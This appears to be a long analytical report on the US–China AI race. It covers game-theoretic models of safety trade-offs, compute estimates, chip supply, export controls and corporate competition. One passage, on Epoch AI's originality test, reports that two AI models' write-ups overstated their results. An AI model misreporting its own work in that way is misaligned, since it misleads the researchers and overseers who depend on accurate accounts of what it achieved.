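When the lead is D = 0.3 and the enmity is e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. The follower gains nothing from the leader's success, so it would give up all its precautions to win, and the leader has to cut its own until even that would not let the follower overtake it. If the enmity halves to e = 0.5 and the lead stays the same, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because it values the leader's success half as much as its own, and a 60% chance of that is also worth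 0.3. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader takes every precaution.

The gap D is the amount of safety that the follower would have to sacrifice to catch up with the leader, not a number of months. If dropping every precaution saved a developer ten months, a three-month lead would correspond to D = 0.3 and a nine-month lead to D = 0.9. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would be 70% in the first case and 10% in the second. Nobody knows how many months full precautions would add, so these percentages only illustrate why it matters whether the American lead is three months or nine.

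### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when chance determines each team's capability. They compared teams that know no one's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
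|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and if capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win.

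More surprisingly, information can increase the danger in this model. A team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Once all capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival knows that it must take risks. It is never more dangerous for all teams to be ignorant of every team's capability, including their own, than for them to have some or all of this information. But when enmity is low and capability counts for little, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

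Public tests of Chinese and American models bring the real race closer to the bottom row of the table. Governments still have reason to keep testing, since tests also reveal dangers and an agreement would be hard to monitor without them. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust. They prefer to reduce enmity, for example through shared research, joint projects or agreement on common aims.

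### Effort when rivals are level

*Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), by the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers, models a patent race in which two firms choose how hard to work as the race goes on, and luck affects how fast each advances. In the model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes. When the firms are level, a little more work can decide who wins. When one is far ahead, the follower has little chance of winning and reduces its effort, so the leader can do the same.

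For AI, this means both countries could speed up if a Chinese developer catches up, and both could slow down if the American lead grows. The same measure can therefore have opposite effects over time. A restriction that keeps China well behind might discourage it from racing, while one that only stops it from overtaking would keep the race at its most intense.

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who had fallen behind tended to take more risks, which gives some reason to doubt that a large lead calms a race. A government may also keep racing when a firm would give up, because a firm that loses a patent race can turn to another product, while a state that fears permanent domination has no comparable alternative.

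### What these models leave out

Both theories assume a clear finish and a large prize for coming first. If AGI arrives gradually, or the second country gets it a few months later and enjoys most of the same benefits, both countries have less reason to rush. A patent stops the loser from using the invention, but no such rule would stop a Chinese company from developing the same abilities as an American one, and the Chinese company could learn from American models through distillation.

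In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety once. Real developers can learn about safety as they go, as in Gan's model. Armstrong and colleagues mention other refinements, including uncertain information and different levels of enmity. For example, Washington might mind a Chinese victory more than Beijing would mind an American one. The paper also does not consider enmity above 1, which would mean that a government preferred a disaster to its rival's success.

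The teams in the model agree about how dangerous it is to cut corners. Many real developers disagree about this, and one that thinks the risk is small will drop precautions without seeing this as a sacrifice. A country is also not a single team, so the American government cannot simply decide to use its lead to improve safety if several American companies are racing against one another. Capabilities also stay fixed in the model, so a lead cannot grow by itself, whereas automated AI research could make a real lead grow.

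### Could automated AI research make a lead last?

Suppose an American developer is three months ahead of a Chinese one when its AI systems take over most of its research, and its progress then becomes five times as fast. In the three months before the Chinese developer reaches the same point, the American one makes as much progress as it used to make in 15. The Chinese developer then speeds up by the same amount and makes that progress in three months. It is still three months behind, but the gap between the two developers' AI systems is five times as large as before.

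Automating AI research can therefore make a short lead much more powerful without making it longer. That might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage if the leader could do something decisive within three months. The lead would lengthen only if the follower sped up less than the leader. This could happen if the follower had too few chips to run many automated researchers, or if the leader used its temporary advantage to obstruct the follower. Copying would help the follower catch up, especially if the most valuable discoveries were simple ideas that a rival could reproduce after hearing about them.

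By autumn 2026 AI was doing a substantial share of research work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

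These figures cover tasks of a certain length that OpenAI's staff chose to give to an agent, and somebody still has to check the results, so they do not mean that 46% of OpenAI's research had been automated. Even if agents did 46% of all research instantly, people would still need the same time for the other 54%, and the whole process would be less than twice as fast.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, beat the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment.

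In an interview published on 29 November, however, the Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. AI could have become more useful in the weeks between them, or Kavukcuoglu may count any substantial help from AI as self-improvement, even if it does not speed up progress overall. The October finding is stronger evidence because it rests on a measured trend, while an executive has an interest in making a company's progress sound impressive.

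Completing assigned tasks is also different from having new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested models' originality by asking them to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of originality. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether they could replace its staff. The answer was "not yet", according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

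AI has so far taken over many parts of AI research without clearly making the whole process much faster, so it is unlikely to have turned a lead of a few months into a lasting one. This could change quickly. The success rate OpenAI reported doubled in seven months, about as long as many estimates of China's lag. If research began to accelerate sharply in an American laboratory, the acceleration could be well under way before a Chinese developer had models as good as those that started it.

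### How much would a state risk to be first?

The payoffs in the model by Armstrong and colleagues imply that a state that expects its rival to build a perfectly safe AI should accept a risk of disaster up to the level of its enmity in order to win instead. A state with an enmity of 0.1 should accept a risk of up to 10%, and one with an enmity of 0.5 up to 50%. At an enmity of 1, it should accept any risk short of certain disaster. If the rival is careless, the limit is higher, because losing no longer guarantees safety. With an enmity of 0.5 and a rival whose AI has a 60% chance of being safe, the limit is 70%.

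An enmity near 1 is an extreme position. It means a government sees life under a rival's AI as about as bad as a disaster that could harm its own population as badly as anyone else's. To hold that view, the government would have to believe that the rival's lead would last, that the rival could turn it into power over others, and that it would use that power ruthlessly. The first two beliefs may be wrong, because AI research has not yet sped up in a way that would make a lead permanent, and a state might fail to convert AGI into power.

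The think tank CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. That advice makes sense only if a country can recover from coming second, and a country that can recover should not take a very large risk to come first. But CNAS also recommends an exercise to study when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which suggests it takes seriously the possibility that coming second would be very harmful.

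The leading country could also use part of its lead to take precautions. How much it can give up depends on the size of the lead, and a government that plans on nine months when it has only three could lose its position. It also depends on how fast research is moving. While AI research continues at roughly its present pace, a country that pauses for two months to run safety tests loses two months of progress. If research became five times as fast, the same pause would set it back by ten months of progress at today's rate, so the pressure to skip the tests would be greatest when the systems were becoming most capable.

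## How does access to computing power change the pace?

The United States has far more compute than China, which is an important reason its AI models are ahead. Two estimates from autumn 2026 put the national ratio at roughly seven to one and nine to one. A simple calculation converts a ratio of that size into a lead of about eight months, or about a year if new methods take time to spread. American export controls help keep the ratio high, but they also encourage China to build its own chip industry and may lead both countries to hurry.

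### Why compute limits progress

Developers use compute to train models, test new training methods and run finished models for users. A company with few chips can still train one strong model if it puts most of them into a single training run. It then has fewer left for experiments, so it discovers fewer improvements. It can also serve fewer customers, so it earns less money to buy more chips.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have substantially slowed China by raising its costs. It also says the controls affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run, which helps explain why Chinese companies still produce competitive models. A strong new model from DeepSeek or Moonshot is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed. The number of experiments and users that Chinese companies can support would be better evidence, but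 outsiders rarely see those figures.

Compute may matter more as AI takes over research. A laboratory that doubles its chips today does not double its number of good researchers, but if AI systems did the research, it could run twice as many of them. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that extra compute would then allow more AI researchers and more parallel experiments, and would let a country put more AI workers into its economy and, if needed, its military.

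A lack of money also limits China's compute. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even if Washington lifted every export control, Chinese companies could not afford to match American purchases.

### How much compute each country has

Published comparisons range from about two to one to 25 to one, mostly because they measure different things.

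The largest ratio compares two chip designers. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, estimate that Huawei will produce about 25 times less total compute than Nvidia in 2026. They multiply the number of chips each company makes by the performance of its chips. Huawei will make about 1.5 million, a quarter of Nvidia's 6 million, and its main AI chip for the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. (The rounded figures multiply to 28.)

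The result depends on how analysts rate the chips. Somala and Bye rate the Ascend 950 at half of an Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that serves as a common unit. A later Epoch AI analysis rates an older Huawei chip, the Ascend 910C, at 0.76 of an H100, and the B300 at about 2.5 H100s. The ratings probably differ because the two analyses compare chips at different levels of numerical precision, and Nvidia's recent chips gain more speed from working with less precise numbers. If all of Huawei's chips performed like the 910C on the later scale, Nvidia's advantage in total compute would be about 13 to one.

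Neither figure is a ratio of American to Chinese computing power. Nvidia sells chips all over the world, and other American companies, such as Google, design their own. China has other chipmakers and a stock of imported Nvidia chips. One year's production also differs from the stock a country has built up over several years.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the compute at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the number and size of a building's cooling units indicate how much power its computers can draw. The researchers excluded one zone of the campus because its buildings had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. The four remaining buildings had a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. The researchers judged that three of the four were running, based on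 water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades.

They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips the company would have had available when each building opened. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye searched for other big Chinese sites and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This is good evidence that no single Chinese site comes close to the largest American one, but a country can spread its compute over many smaller sites.

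Parrack puts the American advantage in total national computing power at nine to one, and Dan Wang's essay in Freedom Frequency puts it at roughly seven to one. *Why America Wins*, an older scenario from the AI Futures Project, assumed five to one. National totals are hard to estimate because nobody publishes a full count of the chips in China, and some of the chips that Chinese companies use are smuggled or in other countries.

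The gap looks much smaller in data-centre capacity, which analysts measure by electrical power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and China over 24, a ratio of about 2.3 to one. They mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities because earlier estimates of Chinese capacity differed by a factor of 15. But a gigawatt may power ordinary web servers or old chips, so this ratio is a poor measure of compute for frontier AI.

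| What the estimate compares | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute produced by Nvidia and Huawei in 2026 | 25 to 1 | Somala and Bye |
| Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger site | 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye |
| National AI compute | 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| National compute | 7 to 1 | Freedom Frequency |
| Power capacity of all data centres | 2.3 to 1 | Everlyn and colleagues |

### From a compute ratio to a lead in months

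To illustrate what such a ratio could mean for the race, suppose that a model's capability depends only on effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and each side's compute grows by a factor of c every year. Algorithmic progress makes methods a times as efficient every year, but the follower learns each new method d years after the leader.

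After L years, the follower's compute has grown by c^L. Its methods are a^(L − d) times as efficient as the leader's are today. The follower matches the leader's present capability when these two gains together make up for its smaller stock of chips:

c^L × a^(L − d) = R

Taking logarithms and solving for L gives the lead in years:

L = (ln R + d × ln a) / (ln c + ln a)

This example assumes that c = 3.3, a = 6 and R = 8, which lies between the estimates of seven and nine. If new methods spread immediately, the lead is 0.70 years, or about 8 months. If they take half a year to reach the follower, the lead is about 12 months.

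With these values, a country's effective compute grows about 20-fold a year, so even a large compute advantage gives a lead of only some months. Doubling the compute ratio R adds less than three months. If there were no delay in methods, the lead would be 13 months at the 25-to-one ratio between Nvidia and Huawei, and six and a half months at five to one. Uncertainty about whether the true ratio is seven or nine changes the estimated lead by only one month. A half-year delay in methods adds more than three and a half months, which is more than the leader would gain by doubling its compute.

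The eight-month result falls within the three to nine months that most comparisons of released models suggest. That is reassuring but not strong confirmation, because other values of c and a would also give a result in that range.

The formula assumes that compute grows equally fast on both sides. If China's compute only doubled each year while America's continued to grow 3.3-fold, the present lead would be 10 months instead of eight, and R would rise every year. The formula also leaves out distillation, which would shorten the lead.

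Another assumption is that both countries devote the same share of their compute to their best project. In the AI Futures Project's figures, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. China as a whole had 15%. If Beijing had put two-thirds of that into one project, the project would have had 10% of the world's total, the top of OpenAI's range. China could therefore catch up quickly by pooling its chips, though there is no public sign that it has begun.

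Finally, the formula assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate however much compute a country has. This is a reasonable simplification while researchers publish many of their methods. It would fail if AI systems did most of the research and the results stayed inside the laboratory, because the country with more chips would also improve its methods faster.

### Where China gets its chips

Chinese companies can buy chips made in China, import foreign chips legally, smuggle them or rent them in other countries.

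Huawei is China's most important domestic supplier of AI chips. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot fit as many transistors on a chip as Nvidia's partner, the Taiwanese company TSMC. Making the densest chips requires advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Export controls restrict the sale of these machines to China, and Somala and Bye do not expect Chinese substitutes until after 2030.

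Huawei plans to raise its chips' performance sevenfold over two generations by making them bigger, which increases costs and defects, and by redesigning them for the less precise calculations that AI developers increasingly use. From 2030 it also plans to stack layers of circuits on top of one another. Nvidia will reportedly do this in 2028 with better layers, which would increase its advantage in transistor density from twofold to fourfold.

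Huawei also plans to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so closely that they work almost like a single machine, while Huawei's planned systems have 8,192 chips. Thousands of chips cannot all exchange data at full speed, so Huawei gives nearby chips fast connections and distant chips slower ones. Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will probably stay about four years behind in both chip performance and total production until 2030. Chinese AI models are much less than four years behind because their developers also benefit from better methods and foreign chips.

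Smaller Chinese chipmakers, especially Iluvatar CoreX, could gain from ByteDance's growing spending on AI, according to analysts in Liu (2026), *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* Such orders give domestic companies money to improve their products even while those products are worse than Nvidia's.

China's legal chip imports depend on decisions in both Washington and Beijing. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that US records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China. Approval does not guarantee delivery, and Beijing has limited imports of the H200 to protect its own chipmakers.

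Smuggling is the hardest source to measure, and the best public clues are prices and individual investigations. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips rose to $2.8 million in November 2026. A rising price suggests that controls have made the chips scarcer, but it could also mean that Chinese companies want more of them, and we can't tell from the price how many chips get through.

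Until November 2026, it was largely legal for Chinese companies to rent the best American chips, which they could not import. They could pay for time on chips in a foreign data centre and send their work there over the internet. ByteDance gained access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway this way, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). The data centre belonged to Nscale, a British company that received 73% of its 2025 revenue from a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. At 2.5 H100s per B200, 2,000 B200s equal about 5,000 H100s, or 6% of the estimated compute at Horinger. Many such contracts could make a difference to China as a whole, although one makes little.

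Renting computing power also helps Chinese developers serve users abroad. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's advantage gives Chinese models a way to spread.

If these foreign sources raised China's compute by half, the ratio would fall from 8 to about 5.3, and the American lead in the formula would shrink from 8.4 months to 6.7.

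### Electricity

Electricity is China's clearest advantage in building data centres. China generates more than twice as much as the United States, and Huawei is using this supply for sites such as Horinger. American developers have more chips but need more electricity to run them.

*Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that data-centre expansion will need 40–90 gigawatts of new power and the equivalent of 80–160 million H100 chips by 2030. For comparison, Everlyn and colleagues expect all American data centres to have 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026. A company that cannot get enough power has to leave chips idle or build elsewhere.

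Despite the shortage, the United States has so far used more power for computing than China. American data centres used 184–231 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and Chinese ones used about 140, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*.

China also needs more electricity for the same amount of computing, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. If Horinger's three working buildings have three-quarters of the capacity of all four, the site has about 2.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with roughly half a kilowatt in the CSIS estimate. The comparison is rough, since Horinger may not use its full capacity and CSIS is looking ahead to newer chips. Cheap and plentiful power makes inefficient chips affordable to run, but it cannot replace chips that China is unable to make or buy.

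The balance would change if electricity became a tighter limit than chips. Suppose a shortage of electricity held American compute growth to 2.5-fold a year while China's compute grew 3.3-fold. An American-to-Chinese compute ratio of 8 would fall to 3.5 in three years, and the lead in the formula would shrink from about eight months to five. China could grow that fast only if it obtained many more chips, and Huawei's expected production makes that doubtful before 2030.

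### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. A year later it closed loopholes in those rules and extended them to more products and countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

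In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controls on the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip for China, to comply with the earlier limits, but the administration blocked its sale in April 2025. It later relented, though by October officials had granted the required licences only for limited quantities. The administration was then reportedly considering allowing sales of a much stronger chip, the B30A. Institute for Progress' *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) calculated that it would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. The B30A offered half the performance of the B300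 at half the price, so a Chinese company could have bought two to get about the same capability as one B300.

The relaxation that followed covered the older H200. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began case-by-case reviews of applications to sell certain advanced chips to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). An exporter had to certify that the United States had enough of the chip and that making more for China would not take factory capacity from American customers. The buyer needed adequate security, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chip, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026).

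Chip controls also became part of trade negotiations. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. In November it suspended that rule for a year, after talks between Trump and Xi in which China suspended new limits on rare earth exports (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, 2025). BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. A Chinese company planning a data centre several years ahead therefore has little idea which American chips it will be able to buy.

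### The rule on overseas data centres

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had drawn attention to remote access to chips, and in August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

A scandal then made the issue urgent. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provided Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and investigators suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his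 ties to Alice Huang. (Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, NPR reported.)

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The week before the new rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Justice Department has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

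On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. Officials had been studying the problem since at least August, so the scandal probably influenced the rule's timing more than the decision to consider one. It may also have affected who was in charge of the rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

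The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The official text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it was published that day. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News gave an earlier date, reporting that the rule took effect immediately on 16 November. Data centres that already served Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

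The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows the centre will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway would be well above it. Linked data centres count together, so a company cannot avoid the limit just by dividing its work among them.

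Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Data centres may still run commercial recommender systems for Chinese customers, such as the software that selects videos for social media users. ByteDance could benefit from this exemption, and regulators will have to check that chips approved for recommender systems are not used to train frontier models.

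The rule's first effects appeared within days, as rental prices for B300 chips fell and Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to Stan (2026) in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. The rule could therefore widen the compute gap by slowing China and speeding up the United States, since chips that Chinese developers can no longer rent become cheaper for American ones. Downing reports that Nvidia had already imposed a quota before the rule, requiring at least 51% of its cloud partners' business to be non-Chinese.

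### Do the controls slow the race?

Supporters of chip controls argue that a country with fewer chips trains and tests fewer models, which gives the leader time to be careful. Anthropic, which would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, urges the United States not to make it easier for China to catch up using American compute. RAND has no such commercial interest and also concludes that controls have preserved the American lead, even though officials repeatedly acted too late.

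It is less clear how much time the controls provide. If China would have twice as much compute without them, R would fall from 8 to 4 and the lead given by the formula would drop from 8.4 months to 5.6, so the controls would add just under three months. Doubling may be an overestimate, since Chinese companies also have less money. Three months could be enough for important safety tests, but only if American developers use the time for them. A developer worried about its American competitors may release its next model just as quickly whether China is five or eight months behind.

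Critics argue that export controls push China towards self-reliance. The controls have strengthened the case for it in Beijing, where planners now promise "unconventional measures" to develop chips. But China continued to favour domestic chips after Washington relaxed its limits on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, so selling China more chips might not reverse the push.

The timing of AGI determines which of these effects matters more. If it arrives before 2030, Huawei will probably still be about four years behind, and the controls will have slowed China during the decisive period. If it arrives in the late 2030s, China may have its own lithography machines and a chip industry that American officials cannot restrict. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* argues that measures like the block on the H20 might buy time, but that the United States also needs to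 invest in talent and research.

Controls could also make both countries hurry. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes a "narrow window" in which democracies can pull ahead. A government that believes this has a reason to build quickly before the window closes, rather than use a lead to be cautious. Chinese developers that rent chips abroad may lose them by mid-February, so they have reason to bring forward large training runs and buy whatever they can. Repeated policy changes create the same incentive, because a company that expects to lose its current permission will stock up while it can.

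There is little direct evidence so far that chip controls have made either government race harder. Beijing called the November rule "economic coercion", according to EconoTimes, but by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI in Shenzhen the day it took effect. At least in the short term, tighter chip limits did not prevent the two countries from discussing the risks. There is better evidence that controls slow Chinese progress. Whether they also make the race more careful depends on what American companies do with the extra months.

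## How much of the pace comes from companies competing with each other?

Most of the pressure on American AI companies to move quickly comes from their American rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, investors and chips, and each can lose sales within months if another releases a better model. In the Brookings podcast, Chan attributed the enormous American spending on compute to a race among these companies to reach AGI first. Ó hÉigeartaigh holds a similar view. China affects the pace less directly, through its cheap models and because it is used in Washington as an argument for moving quickly.

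### How competition turns into speed

A better model attracts customers, their payments buy compute, and the compute helps train the next model. Investors speed up this cycle by paying for compute before the revenue arrives. A company whose model disappoints has less to spend on chips and finds it harder to raise money, so it has a strong reason to release a better one soon.

Two cases from 2026 show how quickly an AI company's growth can slow. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still treats this as a slowdown, and links it to several Claude models that users disliked and to a strong new model from OpenAI. A few weeks later, OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and roughly 20% below its own expectations. *OpenAI's revenue growth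 rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that partly blames GPT-6.2. The competitors Forlini names are Anthropic, Google and Amazon, all American.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $67 billion a year, counting sales through partners in full. Axios reported in October that a $70 billion figure for OpenAI had used the same method. The two companies were therefore about level by that measure, although Anthropic's figure can make it look a third larger than OpenAI.

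OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year. With $130 billion on its balance sheet, it could continue at this rate for almost three years, but it plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 and wants to show growth before then. Investor pressure can also slow a company down, because one that cannot raise money eventually has to buy less compute. OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target, and *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes investors as hesitant.

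Anthropic has no such difficulty. In November 2026 it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic 2026) gives a slightly lower figure of $79.4 billion and reports that Google, Nvidia and five other partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. But by Mowshowitz's count it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, which is about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay for that only by growing very fast or raising much more money.

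Anthropic's new shareholders will have little power to demand speed. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. The company must also balance profit against the public benefit. Competition can still set the pace. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI.

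### What the largest companies spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own much of the compute that American AI depends on. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how much they expect to invest in data centres, equipment and other long-lived assets. Their forecasts for 2026 rose by about $80 billion between January and October.

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
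| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Some of this money isn't spent on AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for only about two-thirds of its investment in the third quarter. The four companies together spent over $210 billion in that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and AI is the main reason for the increase. Fitzgerald thinks spending of a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

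The spending is becoming harder to sustain. Free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell to $62 billion over the latest 12 months from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, it was negative at all four companies except Microsoft. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". He justified the investment by pointing to the growth of Amazon's cloud business. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's presentation of its results, which suggests that these companies would invest heavily even if nobody were racing to AGI. The data centres still speed up AGI research, because AI laboratories rent space in them.

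### Competition among Chinese companies

Chinese developers also compete fiercely with one another, but this competition brings in much less money for compute. When DeepSeek launched its V2 model at a very low price in May 2024, it set off a price war in which Alibaba cut some of its prices by up to 97% and Baidu made two models free. Low prices attract users and push developers to find cheaper ways to run models, but they leave less revenue to spend on the next model.

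The difference in funding is just as large. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls the American advantage in capital "overwhelming". When two of China's best-known AI start-ups listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, Zhipu AI raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million. Anthropic's offering raised almost 70 times as much as both together. MiniMax had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, compared with Anthropic's $2.5 billion. Even Alibaba planned to spend no more on AI over three years than the four American companies now invest in a little over three weeks.

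Chinese AI prices matter in the United States because American companies can download Chinese models. Edelman told Brookings that some American firms are uneasy about Chinese open models but use them anyway for simpler work, because they cost about 5% as much as American ones. This takes revenue from American developers and gives them a reason to build more capable models, since customers will pay high prices only for abilities that the cheaper models lack.

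### China as an argument in Washington

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for proposals for its AI Action Plan. According to Just Security, the responses shared several themes, including energy, export controls and federal action to override state AI laws. Several companies pointed to China to support their requests.

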